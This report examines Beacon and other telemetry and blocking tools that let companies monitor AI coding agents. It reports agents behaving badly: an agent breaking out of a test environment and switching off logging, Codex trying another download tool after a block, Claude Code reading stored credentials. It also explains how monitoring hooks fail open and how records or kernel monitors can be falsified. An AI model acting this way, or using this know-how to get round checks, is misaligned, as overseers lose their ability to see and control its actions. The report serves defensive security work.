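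Beacon also expanded beyond laptops in June. Many companies now run agents in build pipelines (continuous integration, or CI), which automatically build and test code after each change. An agent in a pipeline might read a failed test, write a fix and propose it to the developers before anyone has looked at the failure. Other companies run agents in cloud sandboxes, which are isolated computers rented for a single task.

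Recording is harder in a pipeline because the machine often exists for only a few minutes. On a laptop, Beacon can leave its log in the home folder for an analyst to read later, but in a pipeline the log disappears with the machine unless something copies it out first. D'Souza says that Beacon preserves telemetry after the machine is gone, though his essay doesn't explain how. In general, a recorder has to send each event to outside storage as it happens or upload the whole log as the job's last step. Uploading at the end is simpler, but it loses the whole log if the job crashes or if an agent under an attacker's control stops the job early.

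A code change may trigger a pipeline job, so the "request" is a template that an engineer wrote months ago. Nobody is there to approve a command. The job usually runs under the pipeline's own account, so a security team has to look up who made the change that triggered it. If another company hosts the agent, Beacon can't install anything on the machine and has to rely on whatever records the host agrees to send. The billing incident would be easier to miss in a pipeline, where `kubectl` commands are often routine.

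### Recording what developers type

By default, Beacon records everything it can, including prompts, command output and the full text of code changes. Developers have good reason to object. They type into a coding agent much as they would talk to a colleague, so their prompts may contain complaints, half-formed ideas, admissions that they don't understand the code, and customer data pasted in to explain a bug. Once the log reaches a SIEM, the security team can read all of it, and a manager who gained access could use it to judge their work.

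The harnesses' makers chose more cautious defaults than Beacon's. Claude Code and Codex both leave the text of prompts out of their exports unless someone turns it on, so Beacon presumably changes that setting when it configures them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has integrations for coding agents that send only the model, token counts, tool names and timing unless a user opts in to sending conversations. Docker limits the prompt events in its audit records to metadata. OpenLIT, according to its *Privacy & Governance*, uses full capture by default, as Beacon does, but applies redaction in every mode.

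The comparison is slightly unfair to Beacon, because its full record stays on the laptop until a company chooses to forward it. But companies would install Beacon mainly to forward that record, and even a local file can be dangerous. If an agent prints the contents of `.env`, a full recording may copy the passwords into a second file. The Nx attackers' script searched computers for that kind of material.

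SafeDep calls privacy a core principle of its recorder, Gryph, and promised that it would never store the contents of sensitive files. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Safedep/Gryph package* (2026) describes a flaw that broke the promise. When an agent wrote to a sensitive file, Gryph could keep some of the text in its database. The flaw was in the "standard" logging level, which was the default, although the instructions said the default was the less detailed "minimal" level. releasealert.dev's *safedep/gryph* lists the flaw as medium severity, 5.5 out of 10, and says it affects versions before 0.7.0. Nothing suggests that Beacon has the same bug, but it handles the same material and its default is more revealing.

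A company that installs Beacon can leave out prompt text, raw attributes, command output or code changes. In redacted mode, Beacon masks sensitive parts of the chosen fields on the laptop before saving them. Another mode keeps the chosen fields in logs that the company controls. Both modes limit the size of each event, so the end of a very long output may be cut off. Redaction tools of this type mostly look for known patterns, such as the format of an access key, and are much worse at recognising a customer's medical problem or a remark about a colleague.

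When Help Net Security raised the issue, D'Souza replied that security teams can't prevent a disaster without seeing what agents do, but that developers must be able to trust those teams not to misuse the records. He planned to add finer controls over sensitive fields such as prompts, and to limit which groups of staff could see them. He had argued at launch that publishing the code lets developers inspect what Beacon collects.

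These measures are reasonable, but they leave the choices to the employer. Developers can learn from Beacon's code that it can leave out prompts, but not whether their employer has chosen to do so or who reads the logs. Telling developers this would take a written policy and, in some countries, an agreement with staff representatives.

Protecting privacy also conflicts with the purpose of the product. If a company leaves out prompts, the record of the billing incident loses the developer's request, which was the most useful thing it added. A company could keep full records on the laptops for a short time, forward only the metadata, and collect the rest when it investigates an incident. This would protect most conversations, but an automatic rule in the SIEM could no longer compare an action with the request behind it. It would also leave the best evidence on a machine that an attacker may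 control.

### Was Beacon the first?

Asymptote calls Beacon "the world's first open-source telemetry layer for AI agents wherever they run", meaning on laptops, in pipelines or in the cloud. D'Souza more cautiously told Help Net Security that the company believed it was the first to do this "in a comprehensive way", with a common format that significantly extends OpenTelemetry's standards for generative AI.

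Without those qualifications the claim would be wrong. Langfuse, an open-source tool named in the AgentSight paper, was already tracing the steps of AI applications in 2025, but developers mostly use it for agents they build themselves. Gryph is much closer to Beacon. Ecosyste.ms' *safedep/gryph* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source projects, dates Gryph's repository to 29 January 2026, more than three months before Beacon's. Within its first week Gryph could record Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Windsurf through hooks, store their actions in one local database and export them as JSONL with a published schema. At launch Beacon also recorded agents on a laptop. It added OpenTelemetry and support for Codex and Claude Cowork, but it was not the first open-source program to put several coding agents' actions into one log.

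The claim therefore depends mostly on the words "wherever they run", which describe features Beacon gained in the weeks after its launch. Gryph is designed for a developer's own machine. AgentSight can track agents inside containers, the isolated packages in which much cloud software runs, and export its records as OpenTelemetry. In principle it could also record agents in a pipeline, on Linux with root access, but it works at the operating-system level and has no separate integrations for hosted agents.

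Similar projects arrived at about the same time or later. Trove, also from 2026, works much like Beacon. It finds harnesses on a computer, changes their settings, runs a local OpenTelemetry collector, and normalizes and forwards the data it receives. Both use the permissive MIT licence. Trove differs mainly in purpose. Its five standard measures cover events, tokens, cost, errors and the length of each turn, and it can show a finance department which paid licences nobody uses. New Relic, an established monitoring company, scheduled its own open-source tool for 23 June, with support for five coding assistants. Agentmetry, which followed, supports nine.

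None of these clearly offered one security record across laptops, pipelines and hosted agents before Beacon did, so D'Souza's narrower claim is plausible. The claim is also hard to disprove, because nobody has defined how many harnesses or environments a "comprehensive" product must cover. A few months' lead matters less to a buyer than whether Beacon records more than its rivals do from the agents the buyer uses.

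His related complaint, that the industry lacks a normalized schema for agent activity, was already partly out of date. By May 2026, Microsoft had published a schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM, so that analysts could compare agents from different platforms without learning each one's format. Microsoft built it for its own product, while Beacon's format is meant to work with any SIEM. But Gryph and Trove also have their own common formats, which use different names. A security team that writes rules for Beacon's `command.executed` events would have to translate those rules before using them with any of the other formats.

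## Summer 2026: what tests of agent telemetry found

Nobody outside Asymptote appears to have published an independent test of how much Beacon records. The nearest equivalent is a September trial by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site where security specialists report on threats and tools. It tested numbat, a similar tool that also runs from agents' hooks. The reviewer called numbat's detection rules effective, but chose a rule that was easy to trigger for the test.

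Several security vendors and research teams tested the signals that Beacon depends on. Their results apply to Beacon because it takes most of its data from the harnesses.

### Five agents on the same task

Kovrr, which sells software for managing AI risks, ran the most direct test. For *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), its researchers gave the same task to Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the command-line versions of Codex, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. They ran six sessions and examined the telemetry that reached an OpenTelemetry collector. Codex alone produced 2.7 megabytes of telemetry for a four-step task.

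Four of the five agents recorded the shell command they ran and its output. This helps Beacon, which can't apply a rule about `kubectl` commands without the text of the command.

Field names were much less consistent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI prescribe names that begin with `gen_ai.`, such as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the amount of text sent to the model. Kovrr checked the fields attached to spans, the timed steps that make up a trace. The share with standard names ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the agent. One agent recorded the amount of input text as `input_tokens`. A search for the standard name would miss that agent's counts without returning an error, so an analyst could easily assume the results were complete.

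That supports D'Souza's case for normalization. But normalization also takes a lot of upkeep, because the conventions are still changing. Kovrr counted 614 changes to their repository, 80 of them in the previous 60 days, and found no official release. All 188 stability labels in the definitions read "development". *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on tracking the costs of AI agents, also lists the conventions' overall status as development. If an agent's maker renames a field and Beacon's translation isn't updated, Beacon could miss events without warning, as the analyst's search did.

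Normalization can't supply information that an agent never sent. The table combines Kovrr's report with its follow-up, Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* (2026).

| Agent | How its records identified the user | Did they include approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Company email, account and organisation | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | Company email, account and organisation | Yes |
| Codex CLI | The same details, in its log events | Yes |
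| Gemini CLI | The computer's name and the username on it | Yes, with a person's approval distinguished from an automatic one |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A scrambled pseudonym | No |

Kovrr found that none of the 67 relevant standard fields covers approval, consent or permission, so the four agents that recorded approvals used their makers' own field names. Copilot CLI, which followed the standard most closely, recorded no approvals. A company that kept only the standard fields would therefore have lost every approval record in the test. Beacon avoids this by default because it has its own approval event and keeps the raw attributes.

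A company can work around the missing identities by keeping a list that matches each pseudonym or username to an employee. AWS's *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry* describes another option, a setting that adds the developer's name and email to Copilot's metrics. Metrics are running totals, so this helps more with dividing a bill than with identifying who ran a particular command.

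Kovrr also tested two of the makers' statements about their own telemetry and found both inaccurate. Copilot CLI was supposed to stop exporting rather than use an unencrypted connection, but it sent 407 kilobytes over one, including prompts, without logging a warning. Cowork was supposed to include prompts by default, but while one version of the app did, another redacted them under the same administrator's settings. Unencrypted exports could expose what developers type, and redaction could remove the request needed to understand the rest of a record.

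Kovrr has an interest in these gaps because its product compares agents' records with other sources. Its measurements are specific enough for another team to check, but six sessions on one small task can't show how often an agent omits an event. Kovrr acknowledges that none of the agents tried to avoid being recorded. It cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent joined Hugging Face's internal network with an option that turned logging off.

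### One trace in 1,024

In its report, Kovrr also warns against keeping only a sample of traces, a habit from performance monitoring. A trace is the full chain of steps that follows from one request. Google's tracing system, Dapper, kept one trace in 1,024, and the 2010 paper describing it shaped most later tracing tools.

That is enough to find slow software. If a fault slows 1% of a million requests, it affects 10,000 of them, and about ten will be in the sample. But D'Souza's billing incident happened once. At Dapper's rate, which discards 99.9% of requests, the company would have one chance in 1,024 of recording it. Even if agents made the same mistake 700 times, the company would have only about an even chance of recording it at least once.

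Kovrr does not report that any of the five agents sampled at this rate. It argues that OpenTelemetry is a poor guarantee of complete records because it allows sampling. The risk is smaller for Claude Code's prompts, approvals and tool calls because they are log events, and the usual sampling settings apply to traces. A company is most likely to lose records if it sends them through a performance-monitoring system that discards most of its data to save money.

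Claude Code and Cowork number the events in each session, according to Niemi, so an analyst may be able to spot a lost event from a gap in the numbers. An event that the harness never created wouldn't leave a gap.

A log can also list every action but have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. In the paper's example, a log records a database call but leaves out the query and the data it returned. Claude Code's default export has the same problem, listing each tool call without its arguments.

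### Monitoring Claude at Elastic

Elastic's security team turned those details on. Its April 2026 post explains how it monitors the engineers who use Claude Code and Cowork. The team calls itself "Customer Zero" because it is the first to use Elastic's products, which the post also advertises.

The engineers' machines send their records to a central collector, which checks an access token and stores each product's events separately in Elasticsearch, the company's search database. For Claude Code, administrators push out a settings file that engineers can't override. The file turns on the export of these records, including prompts and tool arguments.

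The team then had to clean up the data. Elasticsearch had stored costs and token counts as text, so it couldn't add them up. Tool arguments arrived as one long string, which the team unpacked so that analysts could search for a particular command or MCP server.

With that done, an analyst who finds a suspicious tool call can retrieve the whole session and read what the engineer asked for and what the agent then did, in order. They can also list every use of a connected service such as Slack, or find unusually expensive sessions. The records show whether an engineer accepted a single action, an engineer chose "always allow", or a setting or hook granted permission automatically, so the team can look for people who have given standing approval to risky tools.

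Niemi describes what could be learned from the data and which detections the team was building, but doesn't describe any incident that the system caught. The post names two blind spots. Cowork runs in a sandbox, and if administrators forget to allow the connection to the collector, the export fails silently. Activity on Claude's website is also missing from the data and requires a separate audit log. Kovrr recommends an alert for when an agent's records stop arriving, because a disabled export looks the same as a week with little activity.

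Niemi also writes that Cowork includes prompts automatically, but Kovrr later found that only one version of the app does. A company that copies Elastic's setup should send a test prompt through each version its staff use.

The locked settings are an improvement over a file that a developer, or an agent with the developer's permissions, can edit. GitHub introduced something similar for Copilot in July. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) explains that the Copilot Chat extension also keeps the collector's access token away from the programs an agent starts. Kovrr relied on the makers' claim that developers can't override these settings and didn't test it. The harness still writes the record even if the lock works.

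### Agents at the level of the operating system

In March, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), two researchers at the security company Sysdig, recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. A system call is a program's request to the kernel.

In one session, an agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it opened a new shell, ran one command and closed the shell. The developer received a single answer. The kernel recorded 64 requests to run a program, about 13 per command, most of them probably for routine helpers. A log of tool calls would contain only the five commands.

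The system calls did not show which program was an agent. Gemini CLI, for instance, runs inside Node.js, which runs many other programs too, so the researchers had to work out how to recognise each agent from where it was installed and which process had started it. They then wrote rules for four events:

- someone installs an agent
- another program opens an agent's settings folder
- an agent reads a sensitive file
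- someone starts an agent with its safety checks turned off

Sysdig supplies the rules to its paying customers. The post includes no figures for how often the rules catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a November experiment that tested whether detectors could tell agents from other programs. It compared artificial agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to an ordinary online service instead of a language model. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector also checked which service a program contacted, and it flagged none of the twins. In most runs it found every agent, but it detected an agent that was active only occasionally in about one scan in three. The experiment covered 12 artificial agents on one Windows computer, a sample the researchers say is too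 small to rank detectors.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July by the endpoint protection company Sophos, covers seven days of data in June from customers' Windows machines. Ordinary work by coding agents had set off rules written to catch attackers. Counted by number of machines, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules concerned access to credentials, and 28.8% concerned running suspicious code. Sophos also has silent rules, which only record an action. Of the hits on those, 38.5% concerned ways of avoiding detection, and 34.0% concerned traffic resembling an attacker's remote control.

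The examples show why the rules reacted:

- Claude Code used a browser add-on from a popular pack called GStack, which decrypted credentials saved in the browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless.
- Codex wanted to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked its attempts with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. About ten minutes after the first attempt, Codex switched to another such tool, `bitsadmin`, and Sophos blocked that as well.
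- Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, closed the user's browsers and ran a script that read their stored credentials. It also listed the logins saved in Windows.
- Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows starts at every login. Sophos blocked the attempt but couldn't establish what it was for.

The Cursor case is the best argument here for a product like Beacon. The analyst couldn't read the developer's request, which might have made it obvious whether anyone wanted a program that starts at login. Seeing the request would help less in the credential cases. Sophos argues that some of these actions are risky whoever starts them, and a browser's passwords end up decrypted even if the agent had a good reason to decrypt them.

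Sophos gives percentages but not the number of machines, so its figures can't show how common the problem is. It calls the shift "not large yet" and the analysis a first pass. It also has a reason to present the alarms as proof that its rules work as designed, though it had already adjusted one old rule because agents kept triggering it.

### What each kind of record can show

The two kinds of record are strong in different places, and neither covers what happens inside a remote service.

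| An analyst's question | Record from the harness | Record from the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer ask for? | Yes, if the company collects prompts | No |
| Did a person approve the action? | From some harnesses | No |
| Which programs ran, and which files changed? | Only what the harness reports | Mostly |
| What happened after the agent had finished? | No | Yes, but often with no link to the agent |
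| Did a remote service accept the change? | Only if its reply is in the output | No |

Developers usually read only the summary that the model writes at the end of a task. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls and found that the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Even a flawed log from the harness therefore contains far more than most developers read about their agent's work.

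Kovrr describes the harness's log as a record of intent. An analyst would need the live servers' own log to confirm what the billing deployment changed on them. Cloud providers keep such logs independently of the agent, but these logs have gaps too. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer pays for it.

Delayed effects are harder to trace. If the agent had scheduled the deployment for an hour later, the harness would have recorded the scheduling, but the operating system's scheduler would have started `kubectl` after the agent had closed. *AgentSight* tries to connect a model's replies with later events by checking which process started which, whether the text matches, and whether the event came within half a second, but none of these checks works well after an hour.

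*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to each exchange between the agent and the model. When the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens it. In two staged attacks, the labels led back to the exchange that had caused the damage. The tool slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8%. The researchers infer from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, but they leave a direct comparison for later. They haven't measured how often their labels connect unrelated events.

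### When the records disagree

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether anyone can check a harness's records. The team examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. They then ran five harnesses on 14 short tasks while a second log, kept outside the harness, recorded the traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed.

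One harness, a research tool called SWE-agent, dropped material from its records without any interference. It accepts one tool call at a time, and when a model sent several at once, it refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, something was missing from 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests. The refused calls never ran, so the log omitted attempts rather than completed actions, but that still matters to a company that wants to know what its agents tried to do. Of the 365 unaltered records, 33 were misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so the other four harnesses were much more reliable.

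The researchers also altered records on purpose. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while people flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the records with the outside log, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations. This method flagged no unaltered records for invented or changed entries. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but those were real omissions by SWE-agent.

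Linked hashes, like those Agentmetry uses, can't show that a log entry was false when it was written. When the researchers made a harness write false entries and then hash them, the hashes checked out in all 28 runs. Forwarding events promptly to a SIEM, as Beacon can, has the same limit.

In the hardest test, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed test had passed, and wrote the same result in its own record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. But the outside log also included the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed all 11 false results.

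None of the five harnesses was Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The second log depended on a sandbox that forced all traffic through one monitored route, which a company could set up in a build pipeline more easily than on a developer's laptop. EDR is a more practical second source on a laptop, though it wouldn't reveal a reply that the harness had refused and left out of its own log.

When the two sources conflict, the operating system's record may be the wrong one. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) examined 13 tools that record system activity and concluded that most can't guarantee complete, unaltered records. With many of them, a malicious program can show the monitor a harmless filename and swap in another before the kernel opens the file. Hernández and Lo Prete used the open-source monitor Falco, whose attack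 rules include 41 system calls, and 30 of those take the kind of input that allows such a swap. The two Sysdig researchers are therefore wrong to present the operating system's record as one an agent can't influence. But the swap takes deliberate effort, so it matters more for an agent under an attacker's control than for one that has made a mistake.

An analyst also has to be sure that two records describe the same event. Elastic matches them by time and machine. Kovrr's *evaluate the join not the sensors* argues that both records need a shared identifier because closeness in time is not enough. Elastic's match is much more reliable than one based on time alone, but it could still confuse two agents on one laptop, or an agent and a developer who run the same command within seconds of each other. When several people's jobs share one account in a build pipeline, the match produces a list of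 possible people instead of one name. A company also has to keep both records long enough. If it stores agent logs for six months and cloud logs for 90 days, it can compare only the last 90 days.

Even accurate, matching records may not show where a mistake began. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted errors early in simulated agent runs and asked five language models to find them. When the models received only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, they recognised almost every failed run but identified the step that caused the failure at most 0.5% of the time. With the full record, their accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because the limited records left out the decisions that contained the errors. Real logs may keep more of that content, as Beacon's do by default, but a company that redacts them to protect its developers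 could lose the same evidence.

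## June to October 2026: from recording actions to blocking them

In June 2026, D'Souza told Help Net Security that to govern agents as well as watch them, Asymptote still needed a standard for writing detection rules, a policy layer that could stop an action in real time, and infrastructure that could take in and evaluate agents' actions across a whole company within moments. By October, Asymptote was selling a platform that it said could block actions.

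### A common format for rules

D'Souza called the rule standard an open problem and blamed the lack of a common schema for agent activity.

Asymptote gave Beacon a rule format of its own. SourcePulse listed a detection engine with configurable rules in July, and Daily Dose of DS demonstrated it in September. Each rule is a short text file. Here is an invented rule in that format for the deployment in D'Souza's billing example:

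```
id: agent-deployment
version: 1
title: Agent ran a deployment command
severity: high
posture: detect
match: >
  e.event.action == "command.executed" &&
  e.command.command.contains("kubectl apply")
```

With the `detect` setting, a match only produces a finding. The condition describes a command that has already run, so a blocking rule would have to match the request to run the command instead.

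Only Asymptote uses this format so far. The open-source tool numbat, made by the AI company Perplexity, also keeps its rules in text files and uses very similar expressions, but its version of this condition would be `event.command.contains("kubectl apply")`. Anyone can translate one rule in a minute. The SANS trial from September, *numbat* (McRee, 2026), lists built-in rules in 12 categories, including theft of secrets, reconnaissance and tampering. Translating all of those and keeping two copies up to date would be tedious, so D'Souza is right that a standard would help.

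It is less clear that a startup can set a standard, because its rivals have little reason to adopt its field names. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a related one for the alerts that companies send each other about attackers' AI agents. They want an industry consortium or a standards body to lead the work.

### What the paid platform is supposed to do

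Besides detecting threats, the platform enforces rules on prompts and tool calls, according to AlleyWatch's October article. In Claude Code, a hook can reject what the developer types before the model processes it, which could keep a customer's records or a secret key from reaching the model. A rule on prompts would not have helped in the billing example, where the developer asked only for a change to a unit test, but a rule on tool calls could have stopped the deployment.

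Asymptote does not appear to have published any of the platform's blocking rules, any test results, or any figures on how long a check takes and how often the platform misses harmful actions or blocks harmless ones. Beacon's open rule format gives buyers some idea of how Asymptote writes detections, but it doesn't show how well the blocking works.

The platform may not be able to block actions in all of the more than 20 harnesses that Beacon supports. Some may report an action only after it has run, which is enough to record it but too late to block it. A company might find that the same rule stops a command in one agent and only logs it in another.

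### How a check before an action works

Claude Code and Codex both let outside software refuse a tool call. D'Souza hasn't explained how Asymptote's platform does its blocking, but hooks are the obvious route, since Beacon already uses them to record Cursor. In Claude Code, a check goes like this:

1. The model requests a tool call, for example a `kubectl` command. The harness holds the call and sends the hook a description of it, including the tool's name, its arguments and the session.
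2. The hook passes the description to whatever does the checking. This can be a script on the laptop, a web service or another language model.
3. The checker compares the proposed action with its rules. If a rule depends on earlier actions, the checker also needs a record of those.
4. The checker answers allow, deny or ask, or gives no answer.
5. The harness acts on the answer. It runs the command, cancels it and gives the model the reason, or asks the developer.

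If a hook returns "allow", Claude Code doesn't ask the developer for permission, but a deny rule in its own settings still applies, according to dak-dev, an independent guide. If several hooks return different decisions, the strictest one applies. A company could therefore add a vendor's hook to its own without worrying that the vendor's hook would approve something the company had banned. If no hook returns a decision, the call goes through the ordinary permission check.

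Codex works similarly. *Compiled Policy Enforcement* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a hook that receives the proposed action, the session, the working folder, the model and an identifier for the current turn, and can return "deny".

According to SAPinsider, numbat collects records from hooks, saved session files and OpenTelemetry. Only the hooks can block an action, because only they make the harness wait for an answer.

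Speed matters because the agent has to wait for each check. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a day and each check takes two seconds, it waits nearly seven minutes in total. A check on the laptop can be much faster, but it can use only that laptop's records. A central service could detect that five agents in different departments had all started reading the same customer database, but every call would require a trip across the network.

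D'Souza's third requirement, streaming infrastructure, is meant for central analysis. He spoke of evaluating actions in "near real time", which is fast enough for an alert, but a decision to block a call has to arrive before the harness runs it.

### When the check itself fails

By default, a Claude Code hook that fails usually doesn't block the tool call it was meant to check. If the hook crashes, can't start or times out, the call continues to the ordinary permission check, according to Anthropic's documentation. The default time limit is ten minutes for a script and 30 seconds for a web service, dak-dev reports. A stalled script could therefore delay an agent for ten minutes without blocking the command.

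Small mistakes have the same effect. If an administrator mistypes the path to a script, the rule never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the session. Unix programs conventionally return 1 to report failure, but Claude Code treats a 1 with no written decision as a broken hook and continues. To block an action, the script has to return 2 or a written denial. If it passes the decision to a background process and exits, a later "deny" has no effect.

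Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can set `onFailure` to `block` for scripts and web services, so that a failed check stops the call. But an outage at the checking service would then stop agents across the company. A sensible compromise is to block on failure only for the few commands that could do serious damage, such as deployments. To ban an action outright, Anthropic recommends a permission rule in the harness, which doesn't depend on a hook.

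A hook failure matters more when the hook is the main protection. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In those sessions, little else may stop a harmful command if the hook fails.

The right default depends on the buyer, and other products have different defaults. In Anthropic's toolkit for building custom agents, for example, a check that times out blocks the call. Asymptote hasn't said publicly which default it chose.

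### Rules about one action

The simplest rules check one action at a time. For example, a rule in Superagent's *Creating rules*, the guide to a commercial product that uses numbat's engine, matches any read of a `.env` file. Such rules are quick to run, easy to read and always give the same result for the same action.

Rules that look for exact text are as unreliable here as in the `rm -rf` example. Daily Dose of DS tried Beacon with a rule that flagged any command containing "DEBUG", to catch an agent reading a setting of that name. The rule would also flag a harmless search for "DEBUG" in a log file, and it would miss `printenv`, which prints every such setting.

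The makers of these tools are accordingly cautious about blocking. Superagent blocks only four kinds of action by default:

- deleting everything in the root or home folder
- destructive operations on a disk
- fork bombs, which freeze a computer by endlessly starting new processes
- forcibly ending every process the agent can reach

A developer almost never wants any of these, so a wrong block is unlikely. Superagent's other default rules only record a finding, because blocking could interfere with legitimate work. In numbat itself, all blocking is off by default, according to Open Source For You.

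### Rules about a sequence

An agent can cause harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) gives an example from Kyvvu, a Dutch startup. A company may allow an agent to read a customer record and to send emails outside the organisation. If the agent reads the record and then sends an email, it may have leaked the customer's data, but a rule that checks each action separately would allow both.

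Kyvvu's software runs inside the agent. Before each action, it checks everything the agent has already done in the task, then allows the action, warns about it or blocks it. The rules are fixed, and a compliance officer can read them. Kyvvu says that the same input always gives the same verdict and that a check takes less than a millisecond. That speed is believable for a fixed rule on the same machine, though the figure is the company's own. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, and Kyvvu's claims don't cover how often that happens.

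Sequence rules can raise false alarms and miss real leaks. One rule in Superagent's guide looks for a read of `.env` followed within 30 events by any event with a web address. It would flag an agent that reads `.env` to start a program and then looks up the program's documentation, but miss an agent that sends the file after 31 events. A longer window (the maximum is 4,096 events) would catch more leaks but also flag many more documentation searches.

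The rule's author wants to know whether the data in the message came from the file, and the order of events is only a clue. Vaughan points out that Codex's hooks don't track where data came from across turns, so they can't detect whether an input derives from an untrusted source. AgentLoupe's labels on files and programs are one attempt to fill this gap, but they require monitoring deep in the operating system.

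Kontext, another startup, also checks the agent's assigned task. According to Tech.eu, its software sits between agents and their tools and checks that task along with the agent's identity, the action it is trying to take and the system the action would affect. This is close to the check needed in the billing example. But it is hard to decide whether an action fits a task that a developer described in one loose sentence. A fixed rule can check a label such as "test maintenance", but a person or a program has to assign the label first.

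### A second model as the judge

A language model can make that decision directly. Claude Code's Auto mode is the best-documented example, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design.

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check by the second model, a classifier. It also skips the check for edits inside the project, where developers can review the changes later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project unless a narrow rule already allows them.

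The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate filter checks those results for planted instructions before the agent reads them.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case and may overrule the flag. The default instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as production deployments, turning off logs and searching for usable credentials. A company can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts.

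In the billing example, this design would probably let the agent read `.env` and edit the Terraform file, then stop the deployment, because the classifier would receive the `kubectl` command alongside a request that mentioned only a unit test. If the developer had instead typed "get billing retries working again", the outcome would be less predictable. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the developer had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

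A fixed rule can't account for permission, but a compliance officer can read it and know what it will do. Anthropic has since added some fixed limits to Auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these, even if the developer asks. A developer who wants to take such an action has to leave Auto mode or run the command by hand.

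### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful tool calls are rare, even a good guardrail (an automatic check on what an agent does) produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. The guardrail detects 99% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Calls | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
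| Harmful | 10 | 99% | about 10 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 1% | about 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst spends three minutes on each alarm, the company needs about 50 hours of work a day to read them all. The guardrail would have to flag only 0.01% of harmless calls to reach one false alarm for every real one.

Better detection hardly helps, because there are only 10 harmful calls to find. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it is one of the numbers Asymptote hasn't published. Sophos has seen agents set off rules meant for attackers, which suggests that ordinary agent work can look suspicious.

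Wrongly blocking an action can be less disruptive than sending a false alert, which takes an analyst's time, because the agent gets the reason for the block and can try something else. Anthropic says a false alarm in Claude Code's Auto mode usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, or ends the job if there's nobody to ask.

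But an agent can also retry after a correct block. When Sophos stopped Codex from downloading Python with one Windows tool, Codex tried another. Anthropic tells Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, but that doesn't guarantee Claude will comply. A company that blocks an action should also block the other common ways of doing it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort the growing number of security alerts. Auto mode's two stages do something similar. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the slower one reduced this to 0.4%. In the example above, that would cut false alarms from about 8,500 to about 400 a day. But in a set of real actions that had gone too far, the slower check also raised the share the guardrail missed from 6.6% to 17%.

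### How accurate guardrails were in tests

Anthropic has published several tests of Auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with a much worse result than Anthropic's.

| Test of Auto mode | Size | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
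| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Outside stress test with ambiguous requests | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures because it comes from real sessions in which the agent had tried to do too much. It is also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

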